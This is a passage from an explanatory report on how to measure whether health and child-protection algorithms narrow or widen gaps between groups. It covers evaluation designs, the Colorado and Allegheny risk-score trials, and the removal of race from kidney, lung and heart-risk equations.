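None of these designs automatically detects harm to people outside the algorithm's arm of the trial. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, points out that giving one person an appointment or a call can delay care for another. Suppose a nurse can make 100 calls among 200 patients, half of them in each arm of a trial. She used to make 50 calls to each half. Now she notices the scores and makes 80 calls to patients who have them and 20 to the controls. If every ten calls prevent one return to hospital, the trial shows 8 returns prevented in the algorithm arm and 2 in the control arm, an apparent benefit of 6. But the calls prevent 10 returns in total, the same as before, because the algorithm has only shifted calls from one arm to the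 other.

An evaluator can detect this by varying the share of patients with access from clinic to clinic and checking whether control patients do worse where the share is higher. Giving each arm its own nurse would prevent the problem, but that usually means randomising clinics.

### What can be learned without randomising?

When a score above a threshold triggers an action, patients just above and just below the threshold are nearly identical, but the action is triggered only for those above it. A *regression discontinuity* design compares the two groups to measure the action's effect. Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey (2025), in *Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being*, used this design to study a rule under which officials investigate a family by default if its risk score is high enough. Children just above the threshold had fewer injuries and more preventive care over the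 next two months than those just below it, and the effects were similar across race. The investigations also made it more likely that a parent went to jail.

This design estimates the effect of the action for people near the threshold. It can't show the effect on people far from the threshold, or what would happen if the agency had no algorithm, since families on both sides have scores. An action that helps both groups equally at the threshold can still widen a gap if a larger share of the better-off group is above it. The design fails if staff can adjust scores to move families over the threshold, or if the same threshold triggers something else.

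A *difference-in-differences* study compares the change over time in clinics that adopt a model with the change in clinics that don't. Suppose the gap between groups narrows from 10 points to 7 in the adopting clinics and from 9 to 8 in the others. The estimate is that the model narrowed the gap by 2 points. This assumes that without the model the gap would have narrowed by 1 point in both sets of clinics. Evaluators can check whether the gaps moved together in earlier years, but not whether they would have continued to. If a free bus service to the adopting clinics started in the same year, the estimate would wrongly include any narrowing the service caused.

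Sometimes a comparison arises by accident. In a large county in the western United States, child protection staff could see a risk score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones, because of a software limitation. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) analysed about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023. Staff investigated fewer low-risk referrals when they could see the score, but the effects were small and faded over time. An evaluation that stopped after a few months would have overstated them.

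If a whole health system switches on the same day, no clinics are left for comparison. Evaluators can then use an *interrupted time series*, in which they project the earlier trend forward and measure how far the later results depart from it. Researchers did this after American laboratories removed race from an equation for kidney function. To study a disparity, evaluators can track the gap between groups over time in the same way. The design works best when the change is sudden and nothing else that could affect the results changes at the same time.

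Other things often change at the same time as the algorithm. Allegheny County (2023) evaluated an updated version of its child protection algorithm. Among the families that staff chose to investigate, the share the county accepted for services fell by 8 percentage points. But the county changed other policies and practices at the same time, and the share also fell among families it must investigate regardless of their score. The other changes may therefore explain at least part of the fall.

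### How large must a study be?

A trial that can detect an overall effect is usually far too small to detect a difference in effects between groups. Suppose a trial has $N$ people, half of them with access, and the outcome has variance $\sigma^2$ in every group and arm. The estimated effect is the difference between two averages, each taken over $N/2$ people, so its variance is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N/2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{N/2} = \frac{4\sigma^2}{N}$$

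Now let group B make up a share $p$ of the people. The estimate for B uses only $pN$ people and the estimate for A uses $(1-p)N$. Because different people contribute to each, the variance of the difference is the sum of the two variances:

$$\frac{4\sigma^2}{pN} + \frac{4\sigma^2}{(1-p)N} = \frac{4\sigma^2}{N}\cdot\frac{1}{p(1-p)}$$

The variance is therefore $1/(p(1-p))$ times the variance of the overall effect. This multiplier is 4 when the groups are equal in size and about 26 when B makes up 4% of the trial. The table applies it to a trial that needs 1,000 people to detect its overall effect.

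| Group B's share | Variance multiplied by | People needed if the effects differ by as much as the overall effect | People needed if they differ by half as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| 17% | 7 | 7,100 | 28,300 |
| 4% | 26 | 26,000 | 104,000 |

The last column is more realistic, because when an algorithm helps everyone to some extent, its effects in two groups will often differ by less than the overall effect.

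Enrolling equal numbers from both groups would cut the trial from 26,000 people to 4,000. But it would require 2,000 people from group B instead of 1,040, so it helps when follow-up is expensive, though not when group B is hard to find.

Little can be concluded when a small study finds no significant difference. As Zhao writes, "a noisy parity result is not evidence of equal effect". A confidence interval shows how much the disparity could have widened or narrowed, given the data.

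### The Colorado child protection trial

One of the few randomised trials to measure an algorithm's effect on health by group was in child protection, not medicine. Child protection agencies in the United States receive about four million calls a year about possible abuse or neglect and can't visit every family. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together*, worked with a large, mostly white county in Colorado, where teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate, and choose about 30%.

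The algorithm gave each child a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that officials would place the child in foster care within two years. A score of 1 meant a risk below 0.5%, and a score of 20 meant a risk of 48%. Developers trained the model on about 500,000 past cases, mainly using families' earlier contact with child protection. It did not use race or the details of the new call. Foster care placement is a contested label because it records officials' decisions rather than harm.

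Between November 2020 and March 2022, the researchers randomised households to decide whether the team could see a family's scores, and kept each household in the same arm if someone reported it again. In a similar trial elsewhere, researchers had randomised teams by day, so families who were reported again were more likely to get a score at some point. Using the score was voluntary, and workers wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

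The analysis covers 4,681 children. The researchers linked them to statewide hospital records and counted six kinds of visit that can be signs of maltreatment, starting 30 days after the first call.

| Visits per child | Without the score | Change with access | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority admissions | 0.543 | −13% | 0.11 |
| Injuries | 0.166 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency visits | 0.137 | −12% | 0.34 |
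| Substance abuse or exposure | 0.079 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.14 |
| Maltreatment recorded by a doctor | 0.012 | −16% | 0.59 |

All six outcomes fell, but none of the falls was statistically significant at the 5% level. Combined into an index of harm, they fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The strongest result was a 60% fall in the share of children in the worst 1% of the index (p = 0.004). The researchers had registered the six outcomes in advance, but not the way of combining them or the test on the worst 1%.

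In an earlier version, Grimon and Mills (2025) reported a 29% fall in injuries. After changes to the analysis, the estimate is now a 21% fall, with a 95% interval from a fall of about 43% to a rise of about 2%.

The score helped workers choose better among children at the same level of risk, rather than sending investigators to the children with the highest scores. The share of families investigated stayed the same, both overall and among high scorers. But when workers had the score, investigators found an injury on 11% of the children they visited, instead of 6%, and the children whom workers decided not to investigate later suffered less harm. According to notes from the meetings, workers somewhat more often discussed who had custody, the other children in the home and what had changed recently. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score summarised a family's history and left workers more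 time to think about the new report.

The trial also shows how messy randomisation can be in a working agency. For some families, a coding error made the chance of access to the score depend on the number of siblings, which the analysis corrects for. Changes in the family let the team see the scores of 80 control children. The analysis leaves out about a third of the 6,852 children who had a first score during the trial, many because a sibling was already in it or because their case didn't go to an ordinary meeting.

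Because the same teams discussed both sets of families, the scores could also have affected decisions about control families. The effect was similar in the first three quarters of the sample, so there is no sign that workers learned from the scores and applied the lessons to control families. The researchers also did not find that control children did worse on days when more of the other families had scores. However, the 95% interval includes a rise in harm of about 0.04 standard deviations for a typical difference between days. That is nearly as large as the benefit, so the scores could have shifted some harm to control children.

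### Did the gaps between children narrow?

Without the score, harm was higher among Black children, Hispanic children, girls and children whose families received food stamps than among other children. All four gaps shrank by more than half when the score was used.

| Group compared with all other children | Gap in harm without the score | Change in the gap with access | Standard error of the change | p-value |
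|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (170 children) | 0.38 | −0.23 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| Hispanic (816) | 0.18 | −0.15 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Girls (2,452) | 0.09 | −0.07 | 0.045 | 0.10 |
| Food stamps (2,977) | 0.11 | −0.06 | 0.045 | 0.17 |

None of these changes is statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant result for the four gaps taken together, but Grimon and Mills later traced it to an error in how a statistical command handled their data.

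The sample-size formula works well for girls, who make up half the sample. The standard error of the overall effect is 0.025, so the formula predicts a standard error of 0.05 for the difference in effect between girls and boys, and the actual figure is 0.045. For Black children, who make up less than 4% of the sample, the formula predicts 0.13, but the actual figure is 0.38. The formula assumes that outcomes vary equally in each group, and a few Black children with very many hospital visits may have made outcomes vary more in their group. The 95% interval for the change in the gap for Black children runs from about −1.0 to +0.5, so the data are compatible with the gap more than doubling. A trial with a good chance of detecting a change of 0.23 would need about 100,000 children from the same population.

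The researchers also present the results in Bayesian form. They start by treating every effect on a gap as equally likely, from a 200% reduction to a 200% increase, then update on the data. This gives a 90% to 95% chance that the gap narrowed for Hispanic children, girls and poorer children, and about a 70% chance for Black children. Someone who started out expecting the tool to make little difference to the gaps would be less convinced.

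Investigations can be a burden, so the researchers also looked at who faced them. Among children with below-average scores, workers without access investigated Black children far more often than others. Workers with access investigated both groups at about the same rate. The researchers found no sign of extra harm among the low-scoring Black children, but the sample was too small to rule it out.

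The size of this change depends on how the analysis treats missing data. The county had no recorded race for 29% of the children. This matters mainly because the gaps in the records aren't random. Children with a recorded race were much more likely to have been investigated, perhaps because the agency learns more about the families it visits. Counting every child with missing race as not Black therefore exaggerates the original disparity.

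| Children with missing race | Extra investigations of low-scoring Black children without the score | Change with access | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as not Black | 43 points | −40 points | 18 |
| Left out | 24 points | −42 points | 18 |
| Race taken from hospital records where possible | 26 points | −22 points | 16 |

(The paper's text gives the original gap as 60 points, but its regression table gives 43.) The direction is the same each time, but the change in the last row isn't statistically significant. It also isn't significant in the preregistered analysis, which used the full 1-to-20 score instead of splitting children into two halves. Each half had as few as 23 Black children in one arm. This is suggestive evidence that the score reduced unnecessary investigations of Black families, and a study in a county with more Black residents could test this properly.

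### What happened in Allegheny County?

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a similar algorithm since August 2016. About half of the county's referrals involve a Black child. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) compared nearly 80,000 referrals, most of them about neglect, from before and after the county began using the algorithm.

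| | Black–white gap before | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 10.9 points | −3.3 points |
| Investigated, for similar referrals with the same score | 6.4 points | −3.1 points |
| Investigated, for the highest scores | 9.2 points | −6.0 points |
| A child removed from home within three months | 3.5 points | −1.7 points |

The estimates in the first three rows assume that, without the algorithm, investigations of Black and white families would have followed parallel trends. For removals, abuse referrals provide a better comparison, because state law requires the county to investigate every allegation of abuse and so the algorithm couldn't affect them. In the simplest version of the analysis, the racial gap in removals narrowed by about 1.9 points for neglect referrals and 0.2 for abuse referrals, which leaves about 1.6 points attributed to the algorithm. Adjusting for the details of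 each referral raises the estimate to 1.7 points, with a 95% interval that just includes zero.

In the same simple analysis, the gap closed because removals after neglect referrals fell by about 1.4 percentage points for Black families and rose by about 0.5 points for white families. We would need to know how the children fared afterwards to judge whether either change was good for them, but the study has no health data.

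Rittenhouse and colleagues count missed cases, which are referrals that staff did not investigate but where officials removed a child within the next six months. These fell from 1.50% to 1.17% of referrals for white families and from 3.02% to 2.70% for Black families. The drop in percentage points was almost the same for both groups, but the ratio of the Black rate to the white rate rose from 2.0 to 2.3.

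In Colorado, where workers were free to ignore the algorithm's score, investigations changed most clearly among low-scoring Black children. In Allegheny County, they changed most among the highest scorers, whom staff have to investigate unless a supervisor agrees otherwise. The effect of that rule seems to have lasted better than the effect of the score alone. The overall gap in investigations fell sharply in the first year and then partly returned, but it stayed smaller among the highest scorers.

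Both algorithms predict whether a child will be placed in foster care, and those placements may reflect racial bias. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite research from Michigan in which calls about Black children were 55% more likely to end in foster care than calls about white children who faced the same risk of future maltreatment. A model trained on such decisions could overstate the risk to Black children. Yet racial gaps in investigations shrank in both places, which is possible because workers' own judgement had also produced large gaps. Bias in the placement data still matters if workers defer to the scores. Grimon and Mills estimate that investigating the 30% of children with the highest scores would have led to more investigations of Hispanic and low-income children than workers carried out without the algorithm.

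The Allegheny study used foster care both to train the model and to judge the results, so it could miss an error that affects both. The Colorado trial measured injuries from hospital records, which child protection staff don't control. Injuries fell, probably not because parents were avoiding the hospital, since the total number of visits hardly changed. Two of the three researchers on the Allegheny study built the algorithm under contract to the county.

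Another randomised trial, by Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, covered 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. Supervisors did respond to high scores in this trial. Foster care placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. The researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities, but a sample of this size could easily miss a moderate widening.

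Haim and Vaithianathan cite research that found that similar tools, used at a later stage of the process, increased investigations of poorer families in some counties of one state and reduced disparities in others.

### Eye tests and hospital alerts

Some of the clearest results by patient group come from screening for diabetic eye disease. People with diabetes should have an eye test every year, but many don't, partly because it usually means a separate appointment. Autonomous AI software makes the diagnosis during an ordinary clinic visit.

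*Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity* used data on more than 17,000 patients to compare clinics at Johns Hopkins Medicine that had adopted AI testing by 2021 with clinics that had not. From 2019 to 2021, the share of patients tested rose by 7.6 percentage points more at the clinics with AI. Among Black patients, it rose by 12.2 points at those clinics and fell by 0.6 at the others, a difference of 12.8 points. The gap in testing rates between Asian and Black patients shrank from 15.6 points to 3.5.

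Johns Hopkins did not assign the clinics at random, and the pandemic began partway through the study. If the clinics with AI recovered from the pandemic faster for other reasons, the estimate is too high. The study also measured whether patients were tested, and testing saves a patient's sight only if treatment follows.

*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* reports on ACCESS, a randomised trial in which autonomous AI increased completed eye exams among young people with diabetes, even though control patients got a referral and extra education about why the exam matters. Patients whom the AI diagnosed with eye disease were also more likely to get follow-up care. The participants were racially and ethnically diverse, which makes the overall result more relevant to groups that trials often leave out. But a benefit in a diverse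 population doesn't show that a gap between groups narrowed, because that requires a larger effect in the group that was behind.

Results for hospital alerts are more mixed. *Digital innovation in healthcare* studied four groups of hospitals, called trusts, before and after they introduced digital alerts for sepsis or the electronic records that carry them. The odds of a poor outcome fell by 17% at one trust (95% interval 9% to 25%), rose by 27% at another (1% to 61%), and did not clearly change at the other two. The same kind of tool may help at one trust and not at another, or other changes at the time may explain the differences.

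The sepsis analysis includes patients' ethnicity, but only as a separate factor. In simplified form, the model is

$$\log(\text{odds}) = \alpha + \beta\,(\text{alert}) + \gamma\,(\text{ethnicity})$$

$\gamma$ measures how outcomes differ between ethnic groups, and $\beta$ measures the effect of the alert, which the model assumes is the same for everyone. Testing whether the alert changed the gap would require another term, $\theta\,(\text{alert} \times \text{ethnicity})$. Adjusting for ethnicity is common and easily mistaken for an analysis by ethnic group.

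An evaluator also has to check how often each group of patients triggers alerts, not just how doctors respond to them. *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates by Patient Race* examined alerts in primary care and found that, after accounting for the type of alert and the doctor, a patient's race had little to do with whether the doctor acted on an alert. But some groups triggered more alerts than others. Care can therefore be unequal even when response rates are equal, because doctors can't respond to alerts they don't receive.

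### How often do studies report results by group?

Few studies report results by group, even for accuracy. *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* reviewed 121 studies and found that 105 did not mention equity. Eight reported how well a model worked in different groups or tried to reduce bias, and another eight acknowledged possible disparities without measuring them. *Artificial intelligence and digital health equity* cites a review of decision support in surgery in which only 5 of 84 studies reported any analysis of equity. Most of the studies in these reviews never measured the effect on patients, so the share that report health effects by group must be even smaller.

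Researchers may leave such results out because their sample is too small to support a definite conclusion, but others can combine small studies. If 21 trials like the one in Colorado each published its estimate for Black children with a standard error, the pooled estimate could detect a change in the gap as large as the one Grimon and Mills estimated.

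## What happened when race was removed from clinical equations?

In 2022 American transplant centres had to stop using race-based estimates of kidney function, and in 2023 they began restoring the waiting time that Black patients had lost because of those estimates. These changes are probably the largest real-world test of whether changing a health algorithm can narrow a disparity.

*What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (Adibi and Sadatsafavi, 2026) cites a count of at least 42 clinical calculators that use race or ethnicity. By May 2026, medical societies had removed race from equations for kidney function, lung function, cardiovascular risk and the chance of a successful vaginal birth after a caesarean. Two societies kept it in calculators for chest surgery and fracture risk because they thought the loss of accuracy would be unfair to underserved patients. *The Movement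 to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools*, a November 2026 review by the American health policy organisation KFF, describes a growing number of specialties and institutions moving away from race-based tools.

Many published figures about these changes are projections. Researchers apply the old and new equations to the same people and count how many cross a threshold. For kidney transplants, they have also observed what happened to patients.

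### How did the old equations delay transplants?

Kidneys filter creatinine, a waste product of muscle, out of the blood. The *estimated glomerular filtration rate* (eGFR) uses a patient's creatinine level, age and sex to estimate how many millilitres of blood the kidneys filter each minute, adjusted for body size. Two widely used equations also multiplied the result for Black patients, one by 1.159 and the other by 1.210. Some studies had found higher creatinine levels in Black participants, and researchers attributed this to greater muscle mass. Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026) call that explanation a misconception unsupported by evidence in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*.

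The multiplier mattered for transplants because priority for a kidney from a deceased donor depends largely on waiting time. An adult's waiting time starts when she begins dialysis or when she is on the list with an eGFR of 20 or lower, whichever comes first.

| eGFR without the multiplier | Multiplied by 1.159 | Multiplied by 1.210 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 23.2 | 24.2 |
| 18 | 20.9 | 21.8 |
| 17 | 19.7 | 20.6 |
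| 16 | 18.5 | 19.4 |

A Black woman with an estimate of 18 before the multiplier therefore had an official eGFR of 20.9 or 21.8, and her waiting time didn't start. It started only when her unmultiplied estimate fell to 17.3 under one equation or 16.5 under the other. If her kidneys lost two points a year, that would happen 1.4 or 1.7 years after her unmultiplied estimate reached 20.

Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021), in *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient for Race*, compared estimates of kidney function with and without the race term for 1,658 Black adults with chronic kidney disease. Without the term, patients reached the cutoff for transplant eligibility sooner. The study projected when patients would have become eligible, and many other things affect whether an eligible patient gets a kidney.

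The changes came in stages. The dates below for the transplant rules are from *6 Month Waiting Time Modification/ 1 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report* (Howell, 2023), an official report for the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets those rules nationally.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 2021 | A task force of two kidney organisations recommends a new equation without race |
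| 27 July 2022 | OPTN bans race-based eGFR values for transplant listing |
| 5 January 2023 | OPTN orders centres to restore waiting time to affected Black candidates |
| 3 January 2024 | Deadline for centres to finish reviewing their lists |

Some accounts give other dates. For example, Boston Medical Center's *New study finds early success in a nationwide intervention* puts the order to restore waiting time in December 2023, when centres had nearly finished the first round of reviews.

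Developers created the 2021 equation by refitting the old one without race, rather than just deleting its race multiplier, so results also changed for people who aren't Black. *Performance of the 2021 Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate CKD-EPI Refit* describes a projection from national survey data in which diagnoses of chronic kidney disease rise by 11% among Black adults and fall by 20% among other adults.

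To restore a patient's waiting time, a centre has to find an old test result that was above 20 with the race term but would have been 20 or lower without it. OPTN then counts the patient's waiting time from the date of that test.

### Did more Black patients get transplants?

Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues published the main evaluation in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in March 2026. They studied 181,314 adults on the kidney waiting list, using data from January 2022 to June 2025. In that time, 21,119 candidates had waiting time restored, with a median gain of 1.7 years and a maximum of 21.2 years. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test helps Black patients* (2026), 7,484 of these candidates received a kidney during the study.

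The researchers used an interrupted time series analysis to compare transplant rates before and after January 2023. HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026) reports the results with 95% intervals.

| | Black candidates | All other candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Number of candidates | 56,344 | 124,970 |
| Immediate change in transplants per 1,000 listings | +5.3 (3.5 to 7.0) | −0.6 (−1.8 to 0.7) |
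| Trend afterwards, per month | −0.10 (−0.17 to −0.03) | −0.10 (−0.15 to −0.05) |

(HCPLive prints the −0.6 without its minus sign, but only a negative number fits the interval.)

After the jump, the transplant rate for Black candidates fell gradually, which the newspaper calls a levelling off. At 0.10 a month, the decline would have cancelled about 3 of the 5.3 extra transplants per 1,000 listings by June 2025. But the rate for other candidates fell at the same pace, so on these estimates Black candidates kept their gain relative to everyone else. In HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates*, the kidney specialist Pranav Garimella explains the levelling off as the repayment of a historical debt. The policy helps each patient only once, when a centre restores her lost waiting time.

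The other candidates serve as a comparison group for estimating how much of the jump is due to the policy. The difference between the two groups' immediate changes is 5.9 per 1,000. If the two estimates were independent, the 95% interval for this difference would be about 3.7 to 8.1, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

Black candidates and other candidates compete for the same kidneys, so their transplant rates aren't fully independent. Restoring waiting time changes who is next in line but doesn't add any kidneys. If every extra transplant for a Black candidate had meant one fewer for someone else, the rate among other candidates would have fallen by about 2.4 per 1,000, since there are more than twice as many of them. The estimated fall was only 0.6, and the upper end of the interval was 1.8. The total number of transplants therefore seems to have risen at about the same time for some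 other reason.

L. Ebony Boulware, a physician who wrote a commentary on the study, said the findings suggest that improving care for Black patients "did not harm individuals of other races". In support of her view, the transplant rate for patients of other races didn't fall significantly. But some of the additional kidneys that Black patients received would probably have gone to those patients under the old waiting-list order. Whether that harmed them depends on whether they had a fair claim to places they held partly because of a faulty equation.

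The waiting time modifications were also made gradually, which doesn't fit a model with a sudden jump in January. Howell (2024), in *1 Year Waiting Time Modification Monitoring Report*, counts 14,701 modifications in the first year, but OPTN had processed only 598 of them by the end of March 2023, and the busiest month was June. The model's estimates of the size of the jump and the later trend may therefore be wrong. The data also include only 12 months before the policy, and the ban on race-based values took effect in the middle of that period.

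*Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications* (Lyden, Miller and colleagues, 2024), a registry analysis, avoids the first of these problems by letting the difference between Black and other candidates vary from month to month. It followed 166,099 adult candidates from 14 months before the policy to 14 months after it, adjusting for age, diagnosis, insurance, time on dialysis and other characteristics. The rate of deceased-donor transplants rose significantly for Black candidates, with no such trend seen among similar candidates of other races. The two studies use overlapping national data, so they aren't independent, but they agree despite their different methods.

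### What the official before-and-after figures add

*2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report* (Li, 2024) compares the periods before and after the July 2022 ban. The later period also includes the restored waiting time, so the figures can't separate the effects of the two policies.

| | Black | White | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a deceased-donor kidney within a year of listing, before | 23.7% | 20.6% | 23.0% | 18.0% |
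| After | 26.9% | 21.8% | 23.9% | 21.3% |
| Deaths per 100 patient-years on the list, before | 5.14 | 6.35 | 5.81 | 5.01 |
| After | 4.27 | 5.17 | 4.14 | 4.47 |

The chance of a transplant within a year rose by 3.2 percentage points for Black candidates. It rose by about as much for Asian candidates, for whom there was no race term to remove, and by 1.2 points for white candidates. Looking only at Black candidates would therefore overstate the policies' effect.

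Deaths on the waiting list fell in every group. They fell 17% among Black candidates, 19% among white candidates and 29% among Hispanic candidates. Li concludes that the policy may not be responsible, and Lyden and colleagues also found no apparent difference between the trends in deaths. The evidence that the policy increased transplants is fairly good, but nobody has yet shown that it reduced deaths. Most of the people who had gained time by early 2024 were still waiting for a kidney, so an effect on survival might take years to appear.

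One clear improvement was that the share of Black transplant recipients who got a kidney before they needed dialysis rose from 11.5% to 15.0%. We would expect this if more of them could start building up waiting time based on a blood test instead of dialysis, though these figures have no comparison group.

Whether Black candidates were ahead of white candidates from the start, as the table seems to show, depends on the measure. Many Black candidates join the list after years of dialysis, and those years count as waiting time, so a kidney may come soon after listing. *Identifying when racial and ethnic disparities arise along the continuum of transplant care* followed candidates for longer and included kidneys from living donors. Within five years, 76% of white candidates had a transplant, compared with 58% of Black candidates. Waiting-time credits can't close the part of that gap due to living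 donation, and Khazanchi and colleagues found no significant change in living donation.

### Who got time back?

Transplant centres modified 32% of Black candidates' listings in the first year, according to research by Jesse Schold, a professor of transplant surgery, reported in *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting List* (Glasgow, 2026). The share varied between centres, and Schold suggests that some may have been better at finding old laboratory results or had more patients who qualified.

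Candidates with a modification received transplants from deceased donors at a higher rate. That comparison is weaker evidence than the national trends, because a patient with years of test results on file has probably had better access to care in other ways too.

Obayemi and colleagues studied Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, the largest transplant centre in Illinois, where the national system identified 274 Black patients as candidates for a modification.

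| Result of the review | Patients |
|---|---|
| Gained waiting time | 109 |
| Lacked the required laboratory records | 104 |
| Had already had a transplant | 26 |
| Had left the list | 26 |
| Had died | 9 |

The 109 patients gained a median of 1.7 years. Obayemi and colleagues cite a pre-policy projection of a similar median delay, 1.9 years. By July 2024, 27 of the patients had received a kidney.

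The 104 patients without records may include some whom the old equations never delayed, but the centre could not tell. A patient who had blood tests at another clinic might have qualified if anyone had found the results. Another might have had no tests until her kidneys failed and she needed emergency dialysis. Doctors call this "crashing onto dialysis", and Khazanchi gives it as one reason so few candidates gained time nationally.

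The remedy therefore depends on contact with care, which the patients often lacked. A patient can prove exactly when the equation delayed her if she saw a kidney specialist every few months, but not if she never saw one. The Chicago patients who gained waiting time had similar insurance to the others and did not live in noticeably less deprived areas, but the study had so few patients that it could have missed a moderate difference.

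The problem didn't show up in OPTN's own figures, because by January 2024 all 230 active kidney programmes had certified that they had reviewed their lists and submitted every required modification. *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (Poff, 2025) sets out a later proposal to require each centre to record which sources it searches, keep evidence of the search and tell patients the result.

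The policy also can't help people who never reach the transplant list. Stanford HAI's *The Complexities of Race Adjustment in Health Algorithms* (2024) summarises a study of how the new equation affected decisions earlier in the course of the disease, using data from more than half a million patients at Stanford Health Care between 2019 and 2023. Stanford FSI's article of the same title identifies the study as *Algorithmic Changes Are Not Enough*. Estimates of Black patients' kidney function went down, but their rate of referral to kidney specialists hardly changed. Referral at Stanford still depended on a doctor noticing the new estimate and acting on it, whereas at the transplant centres a binding national rule moved patients with lower estimates up the list.

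### When the same change helps and harms

A lower estimate of kidney function helps someone who needs a transplant, but whether a lower lung function result helps depends on why the person took the test.

In a lung function test, a person blows as hard as possible into a machine that measures the volume of air. Doctors compare the result with the volume expected for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. Equations published in 2012 gave different expected volumes for different racial groups. In 2022 researchers produced a single race-averaged version, which American and European lung societies now recommend for everyone.

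The table shows the effect on two men of the same age and height. The expected volumes are illustrative. They are based on an older correction factor of 1.132 between white and Black men, and on Adibi and Sadatsafavi's estimate that the race-averaged equation moves the expected volume for Black adults 62% of the way towards the one for white adults.

| | Race-specific | Race-averaged |
|---|---|---|
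| Expected volume, Black man | 3.53 litres | 3.82 litres |
| Expected volume, white man | 4.00 litres | 3.82 litres |
| Black man who blows 3.0 litres | 85% of expected | 78% of expected |
| White man who blows 3.1 litres | 78% of expected | 81% of expected |

With the new equation, a doctor who investigates anyone below 80% for lung disease would now investigate the Black man but not the white man. A disability scheme with the same cutoff would now pay the Black man, but a fire service with that cutoff would reject him and accept the white man. The Black man might also lose the chance of lung cancer surgery, because surgeons use the test to judge whether a patient could manage with less lung.

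This conflict goes back to at least 1978, when the US workplace safety agency required a race-specific correction in its rules for cotton workers so that Black applicants would not lose jobs.

In *Implications of Race Adjustment in Lung-Function Equations* (2024), James Diao and colleagues projected the national effects of switching to a race-averaged equation. The switch could change whether 12.5 million Americans count as having impaired breathing. For one broad type of impairment, the number of diagnoses would rise by 141% among Black people and fall by 69% among white people. Annual disability payments could rise by more than $1 billion for Black people and fall by about $0.5 billion for white people. These are projections of who would cross a threshold, and they don't measure how many people have since had earlier treatment or lost a job.

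Removing race also doesn't remove the need to make an assumption about race. On average, Black Americans have smaller measured lung volumes than white Americans of the same age, sex and height. If pollution, dangerous work and poverty explain the whole gap, doctors should compare everyone with the white average. If they explain none of it, the race-specific figures are right. Adibi and Sadatsafavi express an equation's position between the two as

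$$\phi = \frac{E_{\text{avg}} - E_B}{E_W - E_B}$$

where $E_{\text{avg}}$ is the race-averaged expected volume and $E_B$ and $E_W$ are the race-specific ones for Black and white people. In their national survey data $\phi$ was 0.62, so the equation gives the results one would get by blaming social conditions for 62% of the gap. They cite an estimate, from earlier research of their own, that such conditions explain about 26%. With that figure, the Black man's expected volume would be 3.66 litres and his result would be 82%, above the cutoff. But no survey measures every harmful exposure over a lifetime, so 26% may be too low.

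Predictive accuracy can't settle the matter either. Adibi and Sadatsafavi compared how well each version of the score ranked people with or at risk of lung disease by their chance of dying within ten years. The AUC was 0.60 for the race-specific score, 0.64 for the race-averaged one, and 0.79 for a deliberately absurd score that used the same expected volume for everyone, whatever their age, sex or height. Older people have smaller lungs and die sooner, so a score that doesn't adjust the expected volume for age partly measures age. It predicts death better but would be useless for deciding whether a small elderly woman has lung disease.

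### Heart risk and dialysis ratings

KFF's *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making* explains that the race term in the older American equation for cardiovascular risk gave Black patients a higher estimated risk than other patients with the same risk factors, which could lead doctors to prescribe them more statins. Removing the term could therefore reduce Black patients' access to a preventive drug, or spare them one they don't need.

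The replacement, PREVENT, leaves out race and adds the risk of heart failure. Undark's *Medicine's Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), an opinion article, praises it as highly accurate. In another 2024 projection, Diao and colleagues estimated that if doctors used PREVENT with the old treatment thresholds, about 14.3 million fewer Americans would take statins or qualify for them. The reductions in statins and blood pressure drugs could lead to 107,000 more heart attacks and strokes over ten years. The changes would affect a larger share of Black adults than of white adults.

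We can't attribute all of this to removing race, because the developers also used newer data and the older equation overestimated risk for many people of every race. The projected harm also depends on the treatment thresholds. If a guideline committee thinks too many people would lose treatment, it can lower the threshold for everyone without putting race back into the equation.

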